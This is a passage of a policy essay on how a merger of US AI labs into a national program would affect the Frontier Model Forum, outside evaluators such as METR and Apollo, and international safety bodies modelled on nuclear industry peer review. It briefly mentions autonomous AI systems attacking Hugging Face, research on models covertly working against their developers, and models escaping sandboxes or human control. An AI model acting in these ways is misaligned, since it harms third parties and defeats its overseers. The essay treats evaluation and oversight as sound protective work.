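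But the rivalry between the weapons laboratories has also proved fragile. By 2015 they had held no full design competition for the nuclear part of a warhead since testing ended. The Defense Department had not asked for any fundamentally new warhead, and Congress had restricted work on new designs for much of that time. One design study, for a "Reliable Replacement Warhead", had the laboratories compete and produced innovative designs. But neither side's experts could criticize the other's ideas before the final versions went to the NNSA and the likely users. The committee reported that the way the government ran the study caused deep resentment at the laboratories. In both cases the owner decided how much the laboratories could compete and criticize, much as Hadshar and Davidson would predict for a check that depends on policy.

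A government could copy the arrangement by merging its AI companies into two laboratories instead of one. It would have to pay for two very expensive training efforts and keep the teams far enough apart that they didn't make the same mistakes. Since competition was what made Livermore attractive, having two laboratories would also bring back some of the racing that a merger might end.

Two such laboratories could catch each other's technical errors, but both would answer to the same president. If a senior official had ordered a secret loyalty built into an AI system, the second laboratory might well find it but have nobody it could safely tell. Even the weapons laboratories, which each have a rival, have had outside reviewers. The committee's co-chairs, Paul Peercy of the University of Wisconsin and Jill Dahlburg of the Naval Research Laboratory, testified about their study to a House Armed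 Services subcommittee in January 2016, according to the National Academies.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Independent evaluators could supply that outside view of AI. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model itself. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper says tests on the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

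In the fall of 2026, two companies began letting evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it set in advance, but it also decides what falls within those categories.

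On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was thus willing to disagree publicly with a company that had given it access.

The other result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and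 could not discuss.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own conditions in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
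| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks without pay, and no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

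The rules on publication matter most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

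Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, works under tighter conditions. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee directly.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell far short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and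 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Even so, embedded evaluators are probably a better check than rival labs where depth of inspection matters, because they can see a good deal that rivals can't. A competitor has to rely on released models and published papers, while METR has worked with Anthropic's internal tools and unpublished data.

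However, rivalry helped bring the evaluators in. Mowshowitz reports that Altman made the September promise in response to Anthropic's pledge, which fits the kind of competition on safety that Hadshar and Davidson describe. Rivalry wasn't the only cause, because both companies had also made commitments on outside evaluation under a White House accord. But a national program would have no domestic competitor whose openness could embarrass it into admitting outside evaluators.

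Evaluators also benefit from studying several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could study four companies' practices in the same month. After a merger, METR could compare the program only with its records of the former labs and with developers outside the program. If the program refused METR access, METR would have no other comparable American lab to study.

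### What classification would leave

A national program would probably classify much of its work. Nobody appears to have published terms for outside AI evaluators in such a program, so the 2026 agreements are the closest guide to what those evaluators could keep.

Outside evaluators might well keep their access. A government could give them security clearances and let them work inside the program, perhaps with fewer limits than OpenAI imposes, since the program would have no domestic competitor to protect trade secrets from. But officials would decide who received a clearance and could withdraw it. OpenAI already approves Transluce's staff, but today an evaluator it turns away can still work with Anthropic.

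The right to publish would be much harder to keep. Anthropic could agree to give up its veto because the information belonged to Anthropic, but the managers of a classified program couldn't simply agree to exempt a nonprofit from secrecy law. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence to keep it from other developers, and a government worried about China would presumably remove at least as much. Transluce's agreement rules out publishing results on internal-only models. If a secret program never released its best models, the same rule would cover all of them.

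An evaluator might still be able to say publicly that secret evidence had affected its conclusions. METR and Apollo both currently have the right to do this. Such a statement reveals little, though a cautious official could classify even that. A full report to people with clearances would be easier to preserve. In a national program, congressional committees could take the place of the OpenAI board committee that will read Transluce's unredacted findings.

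Such a report would not replace publication. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains why in a September essay. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore wants evaluators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publication helps in three ways:

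- **Other companies can learn from it.** Cotra says that researchers mainly learn about competitors' safety work from what they publish, because sharing details privately is hard both socially and legally.
- **Outside scientists can take part.** They would suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they may strike a different balance between safety and speed.
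- **Readers can judge the evaluators.** If a group publishes its evidence and methods, other experts can tell whether it did a thorough job or went easy on the company.

The first benefit would matter less after a merger, at least within the country, because the former competitors would share an employer. Classification would remove most of the other two benefits. Members of a congressional committee could read a secret report, but few of them could tell whether the investigation behind it was thorough enough, and they couldn't ask most of the scientists who might know.

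Cotra also says that people have tried a private program for sharing evidence between labs and found it very difficult. She doesn't name the Forum, which reports that its members do exchange safety information, but her account suggests that rivals may share less than the Forum's description implies.

### A forum with one member

The Forum would be poorly placed to become an outside reviewer after a merger. The national program would be its only American member left, and would appoint the whole board and pay all the fees. The Forum's staff know the former labs and have written about how to evaluate models, but it has never inspected its members.

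With six members, the Forum depends less on any one company. It doesn't disclose whether members pay equal shares, but if they do, a member that left in 2025 would have taken about $500,000 of the $3 million in operating revenue with it, and the other five could have kept the organization going. A sole member could close the Forum by leaving, and its representatives on the board could block a critical report without the company having to leave. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A Forum with one member would clearly fail the second requirement.

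METR avoids most of this problem. It says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs, though it does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. That is more than 20 times the Forum's operating revenue for 2025, although the commitments may cover several years. Donors can evidently support an independent reviewer on a scale that the Forum has never reached, but they can't give it the right to enter a government laboratory.

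Only Congress could give a reviewer that right in a way the program couldn't easily withdraw, and Congress would also have to provide for at least three other things.

The reviewer's money would have to come from a source that the program didn't control. Congress could fund the reviewer for several years at a time, so that neither the program's director nor the president could cut the money after a critical report. The reviewer would still depend on the same government as the program, but on a different branch. Private donations could reduce that dependence further.

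The outside body's staff would need clearances, and someone other than the program's managers would have to decide who got them. Finding experts would be a lasting problem. Today an evaluator can hire from several frontier labs, but after a merger nearly all the Americans with recent experience of the largest models would work for the program or have just left it. OpenAI already has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its assessors, and the outside body would need stricter ones. It could not use the nuclear power industry's system, in which operators inspect one another, because the program would be the only operator in the country.

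The reviewer would also need a duty to report to Congress. It could send the full findings to committees with clearances and publish a shorter version that stated whether secret evidence had affected the conclusions. A duty would work better than a right to testify, because officials who pressed the reviewer to stay silent would be asking it to break the law. The arrangement would still depend on members of Congress wanting to act on what they read, and they might not if the president's party controlled both houses.

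Congress has a partial model in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has access but no binding power. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments adopted such rules before the labs merged, evaluators would at least enter the merger with rights under law as well as under contract.

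A reviewer with these powers would no longer be a safety forum, because competing developers would neither fund nor govern it. The Forum's legal form, a business league, would also make little sense for it. Congress would probably find it simpler to create a new body and hire some of the Forum's staff than to convert the Forum.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest one design for a single project that would leave more room for an industry body. The project would do only safety testing and the first stage of training. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which could adapt them and sell access. Those companies would have the technical skill and a commercial reason to find faults in the models, and they could pay for their own forum. But they might hesitate to criticize the project because it would be their only supplier of models.

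## Whether membership could shift to other countries' programs

After a merger, no other American organization would do the same work as the national program, but organizations abroad might. If China, Britain or France ran their own programs, a body with one member per country could do for national programs much of what the Forum does for companies. Its members could warn each other about dangerous failures, compare the thresholds at which they stop training, and send experienced staff to inspect each other's programs.

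The value of such a body would depend partly on how many countries joined. An American and a Chinese program could deal with each other directly, but five programs would make ten pairs and have more use for a forum. There may not be as many as five. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

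### Industries with one operator per country

Air traffic control already has an industry body whose members include national providers from different countries. In most countries a single organization, usually state-owned, guides all civil aircraft. A group of these providers founded the Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO) in the 1990s, and its members include the US Federal Aviation Administration and Germany's state-owned DFS. Members use CANSO to compare their safety management with a common standard. They have strong reasons to cooperate because aircraft pass from one provider's airspace into the next, and little to fear from each other because none can take over another's airspace.

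Nuclear power is a harder test, since governments have long treated nuclear technology as strategic. American electricity companies responded to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit through which they inspect one another. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organization directly responsible for running or building a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged since the beginning. One of them is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. TVA also lists INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), among the bodies it works with.

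INPO is much stronger than the Forum. It has 22 members, about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. That budget is more than 35 times the Forum's 2025 revenue. INPO also expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. It rates each plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced safety margin. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to obtain. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

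American nuclear plants have become far more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and it shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but these figures come from INPO itself, and federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island.

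Operators created WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Many of its members have no domestic competitor, and some belong to rival governments. WANO's *Governance and Structure* lists executives of Russia's Rosenergoatom, France's EDF and China National Nuclear Power on its governing board. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and Chinese companies take part in all four. WANO's *Paris Centre* lists both China General Nuclear and EDF as members.

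INPO, an industry body that American utilities created for themselves, runs the Atlanta centre. The centre's members now include two Chinese state companies and the only nuclear operators in Mexico, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. It offers help to members starting up new reactors, and its Chinese members have brought new reactors at two sites into operation since 2019.

WANO has also kept members that fell out with each other. The Chernobyl plant joined at the start through the Moscow centre and later moved to the Paris centre, according to its operator, ChNPP. Most members belong to the centre for their region, but this exception let the plant leave the Moscow centre without leaving WANO.

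### How a peer review works

WANO began peer reviews in 1991 as a voluntary pilot that drew on INPO's experience. Hosting them later became an obligation of membership, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, describe how a typical review ran in the early 2000s:

1. The plant asks for a review. WANO assembles a team with a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area, such as operations, maintenance or radiation protection. The reviewers come from other nuclear plants. WANO staff visit the host in advance, and the host prepares an information package for each reviewer.
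2. The team spends its first week training and getting to know the plant. WANO briefs the reviewers on lessons from incidents elsewhere.
3. In the second week the reviewers watch people work and compare what they see with WANO's written performance objectives. They discuss their observations every day, both among themselves and with the plant's representatives, who can correct mistakes of fact.
4. In the third week small groups sort the observations and write up the problems, which the team combines into an interim report. A senior "exit representative" joins to make sure that the team understands and agrees on its findings.
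5. Three to five weeks later the team leader presents the final report to the plant's manager and the company's chief executive.
6. The same leader usually returns after a year or a year and a half to see what has changed.

WANO now aims to review plants every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer Review*. In the United States, a review team has usually had 18 to 25 members, who also watch the plant's staff respond to simulated emergencies. Reviewers of an AI program could similarly ask its staff to rehearse their response to a model escaping its sandbox.

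WANO and INPO also review company headquarters, because decisions there affect safety at the plants. This would be much harder to copy in a national AI program, where the equivalent of headquarters would be the officials who set deadlines and decide how much risk to accept. Few governments would let foreign engineers question those officials.

Few people see the result of a plant review. The chief executive and the plant's manager receive the report, and since the 2011 Fukushima accident the chief executive has also received a confidential score, according to EPRI Journal (2017). WANO compiles general lessons for its members but keeps individual results confidential. In the United States, the industry's mutual insurer can read INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what companies pay for insurance. In 2007 INPO was encouraging plants to let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission read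 their evaluations on site. If INPO discovers a violation that a company hasn't reported, it must make sure the commission hears about it.

Keeping the reviews secret helps staff speak frankly to foreign peers who understand their work. But a country's citizens and legislators would learn little about its AI program from such reviews, so foreign peers could not replace an independent reviewer who reports to Congress.

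### What Fukushima showed

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors overheated. The wave was 14 to 15 meters high, more than twice what the plant's design allowed for. The accident displaced more than 140,000 people.

The plant would have survived if its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had upgraded it to match the best safety practice of the time, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012). TEPCO and Japan's nuclear regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. In 2008, preliminary simulations suggested that both had seriously underestimated the danger. TEPCO did not follow up on the simulations and did not report them to the regulator until March 7, 2011, four days before the accident.

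Peer reviewers had probably visited the plant by then, since Wahlström and colleagues expected every operating plant to have hosted a WANO review by 2005. Much of what such reviewers look for was in good order. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012) describes well-maintained equipment and well-organized work spaces on the morning of the accident. But WANO's reviews dealt mainly with how people ran a plant, much less with whether its design could survive an extreme event. In slides from 2011, Felgate, then WANO's managing director, listed changes WANO was likely to make. Emergency preparedness would become a core area of peer reviews, reviewers would examine the storage of used fuel, and WANO would take on "some role" in questions of design.

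Peer reviewers who compare a plant with their own can also miss a weakness that both have. INPO found that TEPCO's preparation for a severe accident resembled that of many other plants around the world. Eight years before the Fukushima accident, Wahlström and colleagues had observed that reviewers relied largely on their own unstated ideas of good performance. They suggested occasionally adding people who manage safety in other fields, such as airlines, chemicals and health care. National AI programs would run the same risk, since they would probably train models by similar methods and might trust the same inadequate tests.

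WANO's standards had also varied between regions. After the accident, some people in the industry complained that its programs were inconsistent, and WANO put its London office in charge of supervising them. An AI body that relied on regional branches might have the same problem, especially if one government's organizations made up most of a branch.

Peers were more useful after the Fukushima accident. TEPCO asked for an independent review, and a nine-person team from INPO, the American utilities and WANO interviewed TEPCO staff at the company's headquarters and two of its plants. INPO then made the lessons public, an exception to its normal confidentiality rules. After a serious accident, a merged AI program would also need people with similar experience to investigate, and it would mostly have to look for them abroad.

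### Reactors, warheads and AI

Nuclear operators can share so much partly because no country's military advantage depends on keeping its power reactors secret. A Chinese company does not become more dangerous by learning from an American one how to prevent corrosion in a cooling system. Operators also have a strong interest in each other's safety, because one company's accident can harm the whole industry. Some American utilities compete for customers, but INPO expects its members not to use what they learn through it for commercial advantage.

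Governments would have more to lose by sharing information about AI than about nuclear power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The people best able to explain how such a model failed a safety test might also know a lot about how it finds vulnerabilities. Even in nuclear power, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what INPO shares with WANO in recent years. An AI program would presumably face stricter controls.

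All three kinds of information that the Forum's members exchange would be awkward to share between hostile states. If one program told another about a jailbreak, the second could use it to attack the first program's models. Warnings about attackers would be little use if the attacker was another member's intelligence service. A program that warned of a dangerous new capability would also reveal its progress to its rivals. The members could more easily discuss how an accident happened, how to contain a model during tests, or how to measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

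Nuclear weapons programs are a closer comparison than power plants. In 1958 the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that lets them exchange classified information about warheads, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories have worked together under it ever since. Even a very secret program can therefore have expert peers abroad, much as designers at Los Alamos have peers at Livermore. But the American and British programs belong to close allies, and they cooperate under an agreement between governments rather than through an industry body.

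The United States has shared much less with its rivals. In the early 1960s it began fitting some weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a warhead. It let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because an unauthorized launch by either side would endanger both. In the 1990s it declined to share the technology with China.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when the United States shared safety and security technology of this kind with other nuclear powers. Ding argues that sharing depends on the nature of the technology as well as on politics. A government can pass on a simple idea without revealing much else. Complex devices are harder to share because they are closely tied to the weapon's design, and transferring the knowledge requires engineers from both sides to trust each other and work closely together.

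If the same is true of AI, two rival programs could fairly easily tell each other that a certain test is worth running. They would find it much harder to share a system that detects deception by reading a model's internal workings, because their engineers would have to describe much of the model to explain the system.

### American and Chinese developers today

The Frontier Model Forum already works on at least one problem that sets its members against Chinese labs. In February 2026 it published an issue brief on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. The new model can gain some of the rival model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of doing this. An international body would need to admit some of the same developers, and the Forum's members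 would have reason to worry about further copying.

A merger could make distillation harder for foreign developers if the national program kept its best models secret, because distillation requires access to a model's answers. But if they did copy a model, the victim would be a government, which might treat the copying as espionage rather than as a breach of a company's terms of service.

Chinese developers have also made safety commitments that resemble those of their American rivals. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set through a Chinese industry alliance. Both sets are voluntary, and signing doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises. Still, developers on both sides have publicly agreed that they should test their models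 for serious risks, so their engineers would have something to compare.

China might never create a single program of its own. The Cairo Review expects the Chinese government to keep steering AI companies through regulation, planning and the allocation of computing power. Chinese AI depends on private firms and intense competition, and a takeover could drive away the researchers the government most needs. If the United States merged its labs and China did not, an international body might have one American member and several Chinese ones.

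WANO shows that such a mixture can work, since China has several nuclear operators in it while some countries have only one. In an AI body, American officials might object that the Chinese members could outvote theirs. Giving each country one vote would solve that problem, but the American program would still be sharing information with several organizations that compete with one another and have commercial reasons to use it.

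Governments have begun to discuss international arrangements. A dialogue between the United States and China on governing frontier models was up for discussion when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested that the United States use its lead to build a global system, possibly including China, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs. On September 22, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The next day, at the UN Security Council, Altman called for national and international standards. Oversight normally means that officials inspect developers, rather than developers inspecting one another.

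### Why government channels might not be enough

National programs would belong to governments, which already talk to each other through embassies, treaties and intelligence services. Officials would be reluctant to let a trade association arrange contacts between their most sensitive program and its foreign rivals. On this view, membership could not really shift to other countries' programs, because diplomats would take over the Forum's work.

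The nuclear industry's experience suggests this is only partly right. The IAEA has sent teams to review plant operations since 1982, seven years before WANO existed. Its teams and methods resemble WANO's, and a full visit also takes about three weeks. Operators nevertheless built a second review system and have kept it running.

Wahlström and colleagues offer a likely reason. Governments agree to IAEA reviews and the results often become public, so the reports tend to be diplomatic. WANO keeps its results confidential, which makes it easier to be open about problems and can make its reviews more useful for learning. State-owned operators in Russia, China and France evidently see some benefit in this, although their governments could have relied on the IAEA alone.

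This confidentiality would be much harder to preserve in AI. A Russian engineer who visits a French reactor probably sees little that Russia's military wants to know. Chinese engineers who visited an American AI program would probably have to tell Chinese intelligence what they saw, even if they had promised not to, and Americans who visited a Chinese program would be in the same position. Each program would then show visitors only what it was willing to show their government. The reviews would become diplomatic too, and operators would lose the main advantage of having their own body.

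Governments also have a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate AI models. In 2024 Belfield listed institutes or offices in the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries, as well as the European Union's AI Office. China had promised to set up an institute but was not on the list. CAISI has since replaced the original American institute. These bodies can compare tests and check each other's results without an industry forum, and could continue to after a merger.

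But the institutes know AI mainly as evaluators, since they don't train frontier models or run them for large numbers of users. An evaluator can tell a foreign colleague that a model failed a test, but the people who trained it can explain which warning they missed, why they thought it unimportant and what they changed afterward. An operators' body would add that knowledge to what the institutes already exchange. The IAEA has likewise used separate programs to review how countries regulate nuclear power and how their plants operate.

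Industry and government channels can also support each other. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their nuclear plants and review one another's reports. The American report for the 2026 meeting in Vienna included a section from INPO on how the industry maintains safety. An association of AI programs could similarly contribute to intergovernmental reviews, and it might persuade members to describe some problems they would not volunteer to a foreign ministry.

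National programs could therefore use an operators' body mainly for their civilian work. It could cover accidents, containment methods and publicly released models, while allies discussed military systems under agreements like the one of 1958. This split would be hard to enforce, because the same model can do both kinds of work. A program that used one model for everything might have to withhold most of what its peers wanted to know.

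The Forum is an American business league and would have to change a lot to become an international association of national programs. When nuclear operators wanted an international association, they created WANO and kept INPO, which now represents American utilities in WANO and runs its Atlanta centre. The Forum's staff could play a similar role for AI, but they would need the national program's consent, and the program might prefer to send its own people.

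### Joint projects

Several proposals would have countries build advanced AI together instead of in separate programs. Like a national merger of labs, this could remove the peers that a safety body would need as members.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a plan called "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Under the plan, the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions. Forethought thinks this would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. But the other countries might have to vote on safety questions using mostly American information. If they kept some engineers who had built models, an operators' body could let those engineers inspect the project as peers, giving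 their governments their own source of advice.

Another paper in the series suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and should encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. The author isn't sure this is technically possible. If it were, companies could keep building other kinds of advanced systems outside the project. They would have current expertise and could learn from the project's failures, so an industry body could usefully include both the companies and the project.

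Belfield proposes a public-private partnership that the United States would lead with its allies. It would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. An industry body would have the most to do during the pilot, when the partnership could still compare its practices with those of many other developers. Once the partnership had absorbed the others, its only remaining peers might be in rival countries. If the allies waited until then to set up an international body, they would have to start it with the members least likely to trust them.

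Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go furthest by proposing to merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They argue that a race for military dominance could tempt the losing side to attack, and that neither side would agree to give up AI because its civilian benefits are too large. The joint lab would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running it roughly equally. The teams adapting the model would be natural peers, because a fault in the base model would affect both versions.

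The main difficulty is that either government could secretly build better AI than the joint lab's. Goldstein and Salib think neither side would fear this as long as the joint lab remained the best in the world, but neither could be sure that it was. Their plan merges only two labs, so other labs would remain in both countries. If those labs and the joint lab belonged to the same industry body, they could compare their models and notice if the joint lab was falling behind. The labs would know nothing about a secret government program, so the two governments would still have to rely on their intelligence services to look for one.

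## Whether the body could serve open-weight and smaller developers left outside

A merger in the United States would probably leave out some American developers, and it could not include foreign ones. Those companies would still compete and learn different things about the dangers of their own models, so they would have much the same reasons to want a safety forum as the Forum's six members have now. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer can't recall. The Forum could perhaps survive by working for these companies instead.

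### Who would be left outside

Congress could write a merger law to cover any AI developer in the United States, including Amazon's AI division, which released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. But the law might leave out smaller firms such as Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling models are also open-weight, because absorbing them would add little to the program. If officials later regretted that, they could extend the law or cut off the firms' computing power.

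No American law could merge Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai in China, or Mistral in France. The Chinese firms matter most here because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Britain has the same difficulty with firms based in the United States and China, which develop most of the world's most advanced models beyond the reach of British law, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

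Developers of open models also have weaker links to the American government than the big labs do. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. A month later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the review's secret rules, but that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An exemption saves small firms some work, but it also means nobody in government tells them what the reviewers look for.

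### How far behind they are

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

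The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Several other well-known open-weight models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days (Ergo) behind at launch.

Other measurements find a similar lag, although its size depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on material that resembles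 a public test, which may explain part of the difference.

The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo follow the same pattern:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling 2 Small | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 72.6 |
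| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 70.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the comparison on DeepSWE but solves less than a fifth as many of Amazon's longest tasks as Claude Fable 5.2 does. Mistral Large 4, the only European model in the table, trails both Kimi and Ergo on all four tests. Amazon's private tasks come from its own businesses and may favor its own model, but that wouldn't explain the closed models' large lead on them. Developers outside a merger would therefore be close to the frontier on short, familiar work but far behind it on long projects.

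All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the labs' internal systems are far ahead and that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside those labs. Developers elsewhere lack the computing power to attempt such self-improvement. If that is right, a body for outside developers would do little about the gravest risk. But the Forum mainly works on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone with either.

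A merger might well widen the gap, since outside developers couldn't distill a model that the government kept to itself.

### Who would still count as a frontier developer

Under the Forum's rules, a frontier model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Raschka's lag measure tests this almost directly, because no closed model that has been available for a year can match a model less than a year behind the public frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo lag by 93 and 177 days, so both pass easily. Moonshot would still have to meet the Forum's safety criteria, but it could not be rejected for lack of capability.

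After a merger, the definition would give odd results, as this example with invented scores shows. Suppose the United States merges its labs in January 2030, and their best released model, which came out that month, scores 100. The program then builds a secret model that scores 150. In January 2031, a private developer outside the program releases a model that scores 110, and a year later it releases another that scores 130.

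| Date | What the program did with its model | Score to beat | Outside developer's newest model | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | Kept it secret until now | 100 | 110 | Yes |
| January 2032 | Still keeps it secret | 110 | 130 | Yes |
| January 2032 | Released it in January 2031 | 150 | 130 | No |

In January 2031 the score to beat is 100, because the labs' last public model has now been in wide use for a year. The state's secret model doesn't count, so the developer qualifies despite being 40 points behind it. If the program keeps its model secret, only the developer's own earlier model raises the score to beat over the next year, and the developer's new model exceeds it. If the program had released its model in January 2031, the score to beat would have stayed the same at first but risen to 150 a year later. The developer would then no longer have counted as a frontier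 developer, despite improving by 20 points.

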